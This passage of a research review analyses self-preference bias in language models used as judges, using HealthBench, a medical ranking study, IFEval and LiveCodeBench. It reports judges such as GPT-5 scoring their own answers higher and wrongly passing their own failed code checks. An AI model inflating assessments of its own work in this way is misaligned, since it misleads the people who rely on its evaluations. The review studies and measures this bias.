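The team rejects a simpler method, *min–max scaling*, which sets a judge's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. If a judge's own answers already have its highest score, they stay at 1 however much the judge inflates them, so the bias can disappear from the scaled scores.

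### The centred score table for HealthBench

Pombal and colleagues measured the effect in points on an actual benchmark. They had 12 models answer the medical questions in HealthBench and judge all the answers against yes-or-no criteria. The weighted verdicts give each model a score out of 100. The team based the reference score on the majority verdict of five judges, the largest open or mid-priced model from each of five families.

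They then calculated how far each judge's score for a model was from the reference score, and subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models:

$$C_{jm} = (s_{jm} - r_m) - \frac{1}{12}\sum_{n=1}^{12}(s_{jn} - r_n)$$

Subtracting the reference score *r* removes the effect of answer quality, and subtracting the average removes the effect of the judge's leniency. The results below are in points out of 100. The last column, calculated from the published table, shows how the other 11 judges treated the same model's answers.

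| Model | Its own judgment of its answers | Average of the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −4.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.1 | 0.0 |

Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5 stand out for favouring their own answers, while the two Llama judges show little favouritism. Scout scores its own answers 2.6 points above the reference score, but the other judges score them almost as high, so the reference score is probably a little low.

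Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves, but the table supports this less well than they suggest. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves less than their usual score relative to the reference, and without Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5 the average bonus is only about 0.1 points.

The two large bonuses don't seem to come mainly from stretching or squeezing the scale. Gemma 3 4B, a weak model, does seem to squeeze the scale, since it underrates GPT-5, the strongest model, by 12.5 points. But squeezing can't explain most of its 10.9-point bonus, because it gives only 1.6 and 0.5 extra points to the two Llama models, whose answers have even lower reference scores than its own. GPT-5's bonus also looks specific to its own answers. If GPT-5 overrated all good answers, it would overrate those of GPT-oss-120B, the second-best model, but it underrates them by 1.5 points.

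The gap between GPT-5's rating of itself and the other judges' ratings of it is less reliable. The six judges that agree least with the reference verdicts underrate GPT-5 by 5 to 13 points, probably because they don't separate excellent answers from good ones. These judges account for most of the −4.5 in the table.

#### Why the table understates the bonus

Pombal and colleagues subtract an average that includes the judge's own answers. If a judge gives itself 12 extra points, its average across 12 models rises by one point, and the table shows a bonus of only 11 points. Multiplying by 12/11 corrects this and raises GPT-5's bonus from 4.6 to 5.1 points and Gemma 3 4B's from 10.9 to 11.9.

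A judge's preference for models from its own family can shrink the estimate further. Gemma 3 4B also gives the two larger Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8 extra points, which raises the average its own score is compared with. When the comparison includes only the nine unrelated models, it gives itself 13.7 extra points.

The reference panel also hides some bias because it includes a relative of every judge and, in five cases, the judge itself. Qwen 3 235B is on the panel and agrees with the panel's verdicts 94% of the time. All 12 of its results are within 0.7 points of zero, so its +0.2 is weak evidence of whether it is fair. GPT-5 is not on the panel, but GPT-oss-120B is. When the team removed each judge's family from the panel, GPT-5 wrongly credited its own answers 1.67 times as often as unrelated models' answers, up from 1.54 times.

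## What changes when the judge ranks a whole list?

A judge that takes a point off every answer doesn't change their order, so researchers who ask for a ranking don't have to estimate each judge's leniency and subtract it. But a strict ranking, one without ties, doesn't show how far apart the answers are. If a judge gives its own answer a bonus, the number of places that answer rises depends on the other answers in the list.

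Psychologists call such data *ipsative*, which means that they can be used to compare items for one person but not to compare people with one another. Abdi's *Ipsative Data* (2022) gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one loves all three and the other hates them all. This loss of information mostly helps a study of favouritism, because it removes differences in how strict the judges are. If judges ranked the essays that Sunkavalli had them mark, the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge would disappear.

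A judge's leniency cancels out completely in a ranking only if it is equal for every answer. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning, the usual judge was GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 scored three OpenAI models 0.101 to 0.108 higher than GPT-5.6 did, so their order stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 0.010 to 0.065 higher, and two of the three swapped places. Across all the models tested, the two lenient judges' rankings still correlated at 0.92 and 0.94 with GPT-5.6's.

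### A bonus too small to change a score

Suppose five models each write an answer, and the answers deserve 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 8.7 and 6.0 out of 10. Each model scores every answer correctly, except that it adds 0.35 to the score of its own. The table shows where each answer places when the model that wrote it ranks the list.

| Answer | Quality | Quality plus bonus | Place | Own-win rate | Whole-number score |
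|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 9.35 | 1 → 1 | 100% → 100% | 9 → 9 |
| Second | 8.9 | 9.25 | 2 → 1 | 75% → 100% | 9 → 9 |
| Third | 8.8 | 9.15 | 3 → 1 | 50% → 100% | 9 → 9 |
| Fourth | 8.7 | 9.05 | 4 → 1 | 25% → 100% | 9 → 9 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 6.35 | 5 → 5 | 0% → 0% | 6 → 6 |

The bonus lifts the fourth answer three places and raises its win rate from 25% to 100%. The fifth answer gets the same bonus and doesn't move, because the next answer up is still 2.35 points ahead. Whole-number scores show no change in either case. A ranking can therefore show a bias that doesn't appear in coarse scores, but the number of places an answer gains doesn't reliably indicate the size of the bonus.

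Chance can also reorder answers that are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models each compared the same closely matched pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the one the judge gave most often for that pair. Over hundreds of questions these random changes mostly cancel out, but a bonus for the judge's own answers doesn't, because it always favours them.

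When a judge moves the fourth answer in a list to first, the three answers above it each drop a place. The places in a list of five always add up to 15, so a judge can't rank its own answer higher without ranking at least one other lower. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data* describes the same constraint in questionnaires where people rank statements. Each person's scores add up to the same total, so nobody can score high on everything.

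The result also depends on which other answers are in the list. If the answers listed with the fourth answer had deserved 9.0, 8.0, 7.0 and 6.0, the same bonus would have moved it only one place, from second to first. That would happen even if the judge's opinion of each answer never changed.

How a real judge ranks two answers can also depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and had them rank the list again. The order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17% of cases, more often when the replaced answer was first in the list than when it was last. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that sorts messages into categories. Adding one option changed its top choice in 5 to 6% of cases, or 15% if the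 new option was a near-copy of an existing one. That model doesn't judge answers, so the evidence is indirect.

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

The largest recent test of favouritism in rankings is the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, scored and then ranked one another's answers to 620 questions. The questions came from US physicians using OpenEvidence, an AI tool for looking up clinical information.

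The judges saw the answers in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. They gave scores from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The study produced 4,960 rankings, each with a set of scores.

From these the team calculated three measures. *Answer Rank Bias* (ARB) compares the place that a judge gives its own answer with the average place that the other judges give the same answer:

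$$\mathrm{ARB}_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here *J* is the number of models and *r*<sub>kqj</sub> is the place that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*. Since first place is 1, a positive result means that the judge ranks its own answer higher than the others do. *Answer Score Bias* (ASB) makes the same comparison with *s*, the average of the five scores:

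$$\mathrm{ASB}_{jq} = s_{jqj} - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_{kqj}$$

*Own-Answer Win Rate* (OAWR) treats each ranking as seven contests between the judge's own answer and its rivals, and counts the share that its own answer wins over all *Q* questions:

$$\mathrm{OAWR}_j = \frac{1}{Q(J-1)}\sum_{q}\sum_{m \neq j} \mathbf{1}\left[r_{jqj} < r_{jqm}\right]$$

If a judge ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, the judge's rank bias on that question is +2. Its win rate is 6/7, or 86%, regardless of how the other judges rank the answer.

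The table gives the results for each judge. The two columns of average places follow from the published win rates and rank biases.

| Judge | Own answer's place according to itself | Same answer's place according to the others | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) | Own-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
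| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |
| All eight | 3.43 | 4.65 | +1.22 | +0.17 | 65.2% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The average rank bias was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), about a sixth of the seven places an answer can move. The bias varied much more between judges than between medical specialties, where the average ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

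#### Why the measures disagree about the same judge

GPT-5.6 Sol has the largest rank bias but a score bias of only 0.32 points. Sol and four of the other seven models had average scores between 4.08 and 4.33 out of 5. These averages are so close that an extra 0.32 points is enough to move Sol's answers above the other four models' answers, much as 0.35 points moved the fourth answer above three others in the example. Gemini 3.7 Flash has twice Sol's score bias but less than half its rank bias, which would make sense if much of its score bias came from scoring every model's answers too high.

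GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra would produce this pattern if it were a strict judge that was less strict with itself. The published averages are consistent with this explanation, and imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5. It ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so if its rankings followed its scores, it must have given most competing answers less than 3.7. The eight judges together gave all the competing answers 4.0 on average.

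But Terra's rankings did not have to match its scores, so strictness is only a possible explanation. Comparing Terra's scores for the other seven models with other judges' scores for the same answers would settle the question. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific tasks, made that comparison for Terra's sibling, Sol, which was the strictest of its three judges. After adjusting for strictness and quality, Sol still gave its own work 0.83 extra points, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Sol's result makes the explanation more plausible for Terra, which *K-Bench* did not test in this way.

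Claude Opus 5 wins 99.4% of its contests but has a rank bias of only 0.97, because the other judges also put its answers near the top. They rank its answers 2.01 on average, so Opus could raise them by at most 1.01 places, and it did raise them by nearly that much. A judge with a much stronger preference for its own answers would have had almost the same rank bias. Opus had more room to raise its scores, which were about 0.4 points below the maximum, but it used almost none of that room.

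Qwen 3.5 122B, by contrast, scored its own answers 0.64 points above the other judges' average, one of the largest score biases, but those answers won only 30.2% of their contests. Its average score for itself works out at about 4.06, still slightly below the average that each of the six stronger models received from all the judges. Like the fifth answer in the example, its answers were too far behind for the extra points to help them much.

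### The pooled rank bias is the average win rate in another form

Rank bias and win rate give very different results for Opus and Qwen, but when averaged over all eight judges, they are the same measurement in different units.

Every judge hands out the places from 1 to *J*, which add up to *J*(*J* + 1)/2. If judges give their own answers an average place of *r̄*, the average place left for everyone else's answers is:

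$$\bar{r}_{\text{others}} = \frac{J(J+1)/2 - \bar{r}}{J-1}$$

With eight models the places add up to 36. The judges put their own answers at 3.43 on average, so they must put the rest at (36 − 3.43)/7, or 4.65. The pooled rank bias is the difference between these two averages, 1.22. The average win rate *w̄* depends on the same *r̄*, because an answer in place *r* beats *J* − *r* of its *J* − 1 rivals:

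$$\bar{w} = \frac{J - \bar{r}}{J - 1}$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives:

$$\overline{\mathrm{ARB}} = J\left(\bar{w} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For this study, the pooled figure is 8 × (0.652 − 0.5) = 1.22. Because it can be calculated from the average win rate, it adds no independent evidence. It also depends on the conditions of the closed pool, in which judges average exactly 50% if they are unbiased and agree about quality.

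The equation also shows that rank biases from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. An average win rate of 65.2% gives a pooled rank bias of 0.61 places in a pool of four models and 2.43 in a pool of 16.

The formula does not hold for a single judge. Applied to individual win rates, it would give Opus a rank bias of +3.95 and Qwen 3.5 122B a rank bias of −1.58, but the real figures are +0.97 and +0.73. The judge-by-judge results also take into account how the other judges ranked the same answers, which win rates do not.

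### How well do the other judges stand in for the truth?

Rank bias measures how much a judge differs from seven other judges, not from the correct order, so a fair judge can look biased if those seven are biased or mistaken.

Suppose only the fourth judge in the five-answer example favours itself. It ranks its own answer first, which moves each of the top three answers down a place. Four outside judges rank each of those answers, so each answer's average outside rank drops by a quarter of a place, and the three fair judges who wrote them each show a rank bias of +0.25. If all five judges add the same 0.35 points to their own answers, their rank biases are +0.75, +1.50, +2.25, +3.00 and 0.

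A judge that lifts its own answer past another pushes that other answer down by only one place. If the judges otherwise agree, this effect can give a fair judge a rank bias of at most one place. Sol, Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are above that limit. Opus is just below it at 0.97, so some or even most of its rank bias could come from other judges preferring themselves. The effect adds almost nothing to the Qwen models' rank bias, because nearly every rival already ranked above them.

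There is another explanation for the Qwen judges' results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. If the other judges put those answers at 7.0, the random judge would show a rank bias of +2.5 without favouring anyone. A judge that was only partly guessing would show a smaller bias. For Qwen 3.5 122B, ranking at random about a third of the time would be enough to produce the whole +0.73. Ansari and colleagues take the Qwen results as clear evidence that even models with weak answers favour themselves. That may be right, but we would first want to know whether the Qwen judges also rank other models' weak answers too high.

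#### A relative on the panel

One of the seven outside judges always comes from the same developer as the answer's author. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure mixes each judge's own answer with its sibling's, but combining it with the 1.22 allows a rough separation. Let *x* be how far judges lift their own answers, compared with the six unrelated judges, and *y* how far they lift their siblings' answers:

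$$x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22 \qquad\qquad \frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27$$

Solving gives about 1.39 places for *x* and 1.16 for *y*. If both published figures are plain averages, the models favoured their siblings nearly as much as themselves, and having a sibling among the outside judges slightly lowered the main result. This fits *K-Bench*, where Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth.

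#### What physicians think

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide some human evidence on how far to trust the other judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, they collected the 620 questions and had 149 physicians compare answers by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

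The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the physicians' and −1 the reverse, Gemini's rankings averaged 0.467, Claude's 0.267 and GPT-5.5's −0.200. Combining the three judges gave −0.067, or practically no agreement in order. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility, whereas the physicians liked them least on all five criteria.

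With only four systems to rank, swapping one neighbouring pair changes this correlation by 0.33, so the exact values mean little. The physicians are an imperfect reference too, since two who rated the same pair came within one step of each other on a five-step scale only about three quarters of the time. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and its own tool came first. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating the average of several model judges as the truth, particularly in the middle of the list, where Sol's and Terra's answers ranked.

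If physicians placed Sol's newer answers near the top, most of its apparent bias would be good judgment. GPT-5.5's poor results make that less likely, but it is an older model. Ansari and colleagues have begun but not completed a blinded physician review of the new answers.

#### Scores given with the rivals in view

The judges in this study saw all eight answers together when scoring them, so their score bias might be different if they scored answers one at a time. For example, a judge might lower an answer's completeness score after seeing a more complete answer.

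Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, found that surrounding text can change the score of an identical answer. Six judges rated answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing what six other people had supposedly said about the question. The remarks changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different judges. The judges were not grading the remarks, as they would the other answers in a list, so the size of the effect may differ when they rank a list. But if judges also react differently to the other answers in a list, the format could cause some of the differences in score bias between Terra, Opus and Qwen.

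The narrow confidence intervals don't account for any of these problems. They reflect the choice of questions, but they can't include variation between repeated answers or rankings, because each model answered each question and each judge ranked each list only once. They also don't show how the results would change with a different set of eight models.

### Without a rubric, and in longer conversations

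The five criteria might have encouraged the judges to favour certain styles, so Ansari and colleagues had all eight judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions again, on overall quality alone. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as before. Seven judges still clearly favoured their own answers, all except Qwen 3.8 27B, whose bias of +0.16 could be due to chance.

The rankings with and without criteria agreed on the order of any two answers 91.5% of the time, but the complete order of all eight matched in only 16.1% of cases. Each list contains 28 pairs, so a disagreement rate of 8.5% means more than two reversed pairs per list on average, usually between answers of similar quality. The test supports the claim that these five broad criteria neither caused the bias nor reduced it, which is narrower than Ansari and colleagues' conclusion that rubric design is not an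 effective way to control self-preference.

The team also tested conversations, using 200 training cases in which one of the eight models played the doctor and Mistral Small 3.1 played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four of them the doctor's, and the judges ranked all eight models' conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places respectively, about half as large as for single answers, with no clear trend.

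Although these averages were steady, individual measures changed a lot. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations of the eight models after two turns and the worst after eight turns. Its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive, at +0.62 after two turns and +0.41 after eight. Terra's score bias rose from −0.36 to +0.08, while its rank bias barely changed, from +0.87 to +0.90. If Terra gives itself low scores because it is strict, its strictness must depend on what it is judging.

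Doubling the length of a single answer was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places, regardless of the judge. Judges favoured their own single answers less when those answers were longer than usual, possibly because long answers already ranked high with every judge and had less room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the conversations judges favoured themselves more when their own side had written more than usual.

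## Does showing two answers side by side make the bias larger?

Showing two answers side by side probably makes the bias larger, but how much larger is uncertain. In the most direct test, Pombal and colleagues had the same judges assess the same answers in several formats. The judges favoured their own answers clearly more when they compared two answers than when they scored answers directly or checked them against criteria. The last two formats gave similar results.

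The answers came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss series acted as judges in four formats:

| Format | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, one criterion at a time | One answer and one criterion | Met or not met |
| Rubric, all criteria at once | One answer and all the criteria | A verdict on each criterion |
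| Direct scoring | One answer and all the criteria | The fraction of criteria met, such as 2/3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two answers and all the criteria | The better answer, or a tie |

The judges received the same criteria in every format, which makes the comparison fairer but the direct scoring unusual. Here the judge counts how many criteria an answer meets, whereas many scoring prompts ask for an overall impression from 1 to 10. Scores of that kind might behave less like rubric scores.

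### Putting all the formats on one scale

Pombal and colleagues convert every result into a win, a tie or a loss for one answer against another. With rubrics and direct scores, the answer that meets the larger share of criteria wins. In a pairwise comparison, the result is a tie if the judge's verdicts contradict each other when the answers are shown in the two orders. The correct result, which comes from the program's checks, is also expressed as a win, a tie or a loss.

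Suppose a judge's own answer meets two of three criteria and a rival's meets all three, so the judge's answer should lose. If the judge wrongly marks its own answer as meeting the third criterion, both answers score 3/3 and tie. The judge has *overestimated* its own answer, meaning it gave a tie or a win to an answer that should have lost.

The team then divides how often a judge overestimates itself by how often it overestimates unrelated models:

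$$R_J = \frac{O_{JJ}}{\frac{1}{|U_J|}\sum_{m \in U_J} O_{Jm}}$$

Here *O*<sub>Jm</sub> is the share of model *m*'s deserved losses that judge *J* turns into ties or wins, and *U*<sub>J</sub> is the set of models outside the judge's family. If a judge overestimates its own answers in 60% of the comparisons they should lose, and unrelated models' answers in 50%, the ratio is 1.2. A lenient judge that overestimates all models' answers equally often has a ratio of 1.

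When the nine judges assess one criterion at a time, their ratios range from 1.01 to 1.20 and average about 1.08. Only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick have ratios clearly above 1. Pombal and colleagues describe the pairwise ratios as significantly higher, but show them only in a chart without exact figures.

They also left GPT-5 and two Claude models out of the comparison of formats to save money. When they tested all 12 judges on one criterion at a time, GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.66. The gap between formats could well differ for strong proprietary judges, which many leaderboards use.

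### Undeserved ties and undeserved wins

The 541 prompts have only 834 criteria in total, so many answers are judged on just one. If an answer fails its only criterion and the rival's answer passes, a single mistake by the judge produces a tie. An undeserved win takes two mistakes, because the judge must pass the first answer and fail the rival's. This is probably why nearly all the cases where judges overrated their own answers under rubric scoring were ties. In a pairwise comparison, the worse answer wins if the judge prefers it in both orders.

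Counting only undeserved wins would change which judges look biased. The last column below is a rough estimate from the published shares:

| Judge | Wins as a share of overestimates, own answers | Wins as a share of overestimates, other models' answers | Ratio with ties and wins | Estimated ratio with wins only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 8.1% | 5.0% | 1.17 | 1.9 |
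| Gemma 3 27B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 5.1% | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 1.66 | 0.9 |

There were few such wins, so these estimates are noisy. Still, Qwen 3 4B goes from looking fair to looking strongly biased, and GPT-5 does the reverse. The difference between pairwise comparison and rubric scoring may also depend on how ties are treated.

In pairwise comparison, ties can also hide bias. A judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. It therefore overestimates every answer that should lose, whoever wrote it, and its ratio is exactly 1. Position bias pulls pairwise ratios towards 1, so it can't explain why they were higher.

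### Small baselines make large ratios

A ratio can be large because the judge greatly overestimates itself or because it hardly ever overestimates anyone else. The highest ratios come from LiveCodeBench, a programming test in which each criterion is whether the code passes a particular automated check. The table gives the share of failed checks that four judges wrongly marked as passed:

| Judge | Own code | Unrelated models' code | Difference (points) | Ratio |
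|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.3 |

GPT-5 favours itself most, whether the bias is measured as a ratio or as a difference in points. Maverick has a larger difference in points than GPT-oss-120B, but GPT-oss-120B's ratio is more than four times Maverick's.

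GPT-5's ratio of 20 also comes from comparisons with models that are much weaker at programming, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. The team therefore compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only checks that both models had failed. The bias was still large, with ratios of 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

GPT-5 made too few mistakes on IFEval for a reliable ratio. It wrongly passed 7 (22%) of the 32 criteria that its own answers had failed, compared with 15% for unrelated models. Counted by criterion, the ratio is 1.47, but with two fewer mistakes it would have been 1.05.

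A high baseline instead limits the ratio that rubric scoring can produce, however much a lenient judge favours itself. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of the IFEval criteria that unrelated models had failed and 98.6% of those that it had failed itself, a ratio of 1.03. Passing all of its own failures would have raised the ratio to only 1.04.

The comparison of formats is less certain because the ratio also depends on how often the judge makes mistakes overall. Suppose that under rubric scoring a judge overestimates its own answers 90% of the time and unrelated models' answers 82% of the time, a ratio of 1.10. If it makes fewer mistakes in pairwise comparison, the rates might fall to 40% and 32%. The ratio would rise to 1.25, although the difference is still 8 points. Pombal and colleagues publish the rates behind their rubric ratios but not those behind the pairwise ones, so some of the gap between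 formats could come from different overall error rates.

A lower ratio doesn't make rubric scoring safe, either. The bonus of 4.6 points that GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench arose under rubric scoring.

### Irrelevant features sway choices more than scores

Studies of other biases also suggest that comparing answers makes judges easier to mislead. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other only looks better. GPT-4o mini favoured the right answer in 78.1% of pairs when it scored the answers separately, but in 68.0% when it compared them. The stronger GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 87.8% to 85.9%.

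The judges often chose the worse answer even when their explanations accurately described its weaknesses. The team read the explanations for 100 mistaken pairwise verdicts and found this in 64 of them.

Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily a change of style can reverse a verdict. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer from a pair to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, without changing the facts. Four Llama and Qwen judges then assessed the pair again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, but in 9% when they scored them separately.

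Style may not explain all of the 35%. The three kinds of rewriting gave almost the same result (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), so perhaps any rewriting by o3-mini would have had a similar effect, or the judges' verdicts were already unstable. A neutral rewrite would have helped to show how much of the effect came from style.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues made one answer more assertive without changing how well it followed the formatting instructions, which were all the judges were supposed to assess. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. When the assertive answer broke one or two instructions, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

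A judge's preference for its own style could work the same way as a preference for assertive answers. But neither study measured whether judges favoured their own answers, so this evidence is indirect.

### Pairwise judgments can still be more accurate

Despite these weaknesses, pairwise comparison often agrees with people more than separate scoring does. Jeong and colleagues also found that, on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time when it compared the answers and 52.3% when it scored them separately. Ties between whole-number scores may account for part of the gap.

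In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, using different prompts to produce three levels of quality. Practising attorneys then assessed the answers. Their pairwise judgments put the levels in nearly the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. The pairwise judgments also took less than half as long.

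In individual judgments, the difference was smaller. The answer meant to be better came out ahead 67% of the time in pairwise comparisons and 54% of the time with rubrics. AI graders showed the same pattern as the attorneys. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports that GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers than when it used the rubric. But the survey also mentions a test on US exams in which comparing answers to each other, with the rubric available, did no better than ordinary rubric grading.

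One model wrote all the answers in *JudgmentBench*, so the experiment can't show whether a judge favours its own work over a rival's. A pairwise judge could order most answers correctly and still give its own an undeserved advantage.

Surface features can affect ratings more than comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences*, an earlier study of human and AI judges, found that 60% of the time, ratings and direct comparisons gave different results about which answer was better. People gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred more accurate ones when they compared two answers directly.

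### Seeing a rival and having to choose

In pairwise comparison, unlike separate scoring, the judge sees a rival answer and has to choose between the two. Scoring two answers side by side helps to distinguish the effects of these differences on bias, because the judge sees the rival but doesn't have to pick a winner.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested all three arrangements, but for accuracy rather than self-preference. The results below are for the hardest chat questions in the RewardBench test, which include the misleading pairs that Jeong and colleagues used. The judges gave their verdicts without writing out their reasoning first.

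| Judge | Separate scores | Scores given side by side | Choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 45.0% | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 39.3% | 36.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 54.4% | 43.0% | 50.7% |

Showing judges both answers while still asking for scores lowered every judge's accuracy by 9 to 14 points. Asking for a choice instead of scores had no consistent further effect. GPT-4o regained almost all of its lost accuracy, while Llama and Mistral got slightly worse. Prometheus reached 50.7%, about what guessing would achieve, so its apparent improvement may not be real.

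Showing the judge both answers together therefore seems to be the main problem when one answer is designed to mislead. On ordinary questions from MT-Bench, it can make the judge more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 83.2% when it scored answers separately to 86.8% when it scored them side by side, and Mistral's rose from 74.0% to 80.4%.

Jeong and colleagues reached a similar result with a method called PrePair. The judge first assesses each answer without seeing the other, then uses both assessments to choose between them. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with separate scores. When the judge assessed each answer with both in view, its accuracy was only 68.7%. It had to choose between the answers either way, so the improvement must have come from assessing each answer alone. GPT-4o, which had less to gain, reached 86.2% with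 both methods.

Having to choose may matter more when the answers are about equally good, because a judge's slight preference for its own style can then decide the verdict, as in a ranking without ties. Ties were rare in Tripathi and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, which fits this explanation.

Pombal and colleagues suggest another reason why seeing a rival could increase self-preference, which is that the contrast may help a judge recognise its own answer. Under rubric scoring on LiveCodeBench, the judges' average ratio was 1.88 for answers they identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, where the team compared the formats, the figures were 1.16 and 1.09, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges saw only one answer at a time in this test, so it doesn't show whether a rival makes recognition easier.

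Self-preference bias also depends on how the judge chooses. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, judges compared two answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, even though the judges still saw both answers and had to choose between them.

No study appears to have varied both causes while measuring self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues collected both separate scores and pairwise choices in 2024, but the two sets of figures aren't on the same scale. They divided the judge's score for its own answer by the sum of both scores, so even a 5 against a 1 becomes a preference of only 0.83, whereas a pairwise preference can reach 1. A lower figure for scores therefore doesn't show that scoring reduces the bias.

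In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges see the rival answers both when they score and when they rank. The study's measures still disagree, so seeing rivals can't be the only reason that formats give different results. But differences in leniency affect the scores and not the rankings, so it is hard to isolate the effect of having to rank the answers. A cleaner test would have each judge score its own answer alone, score it beside a rival's, and then choose between the two. It would also need to treat ties the same way throughout and report the underlying rates as well as the ratios.

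## Which findings carry over from one format to another?

Few findings about self-preference carry over unchanged from one format to another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judges only chose between two answers, which they list as a limitation, and they suggest extending the method to scores and rankings. Other teams have since tested some of the same ideas in those formats, but they mostly used different models and tasks too, so the format alone may not explain a different result.

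The link between bias and self-recognition carries over best. The evidence on reasoning is mixed, and revealing an answer's author to the judge had opposite effects in a ranking study and a scoring study.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In pairwise tests, Chen and colleagues compared judges' immediate verdicts with the verdicts the same judges gave after writing out their reasoning. They also tested five models that were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and produce long chains of reasoning by default. Judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and the five long-reasoning models picked theirs least often. The improvement was larger in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, perhaps because working through a problem exposes a calculation mistake more easily than a gap in knowledge.

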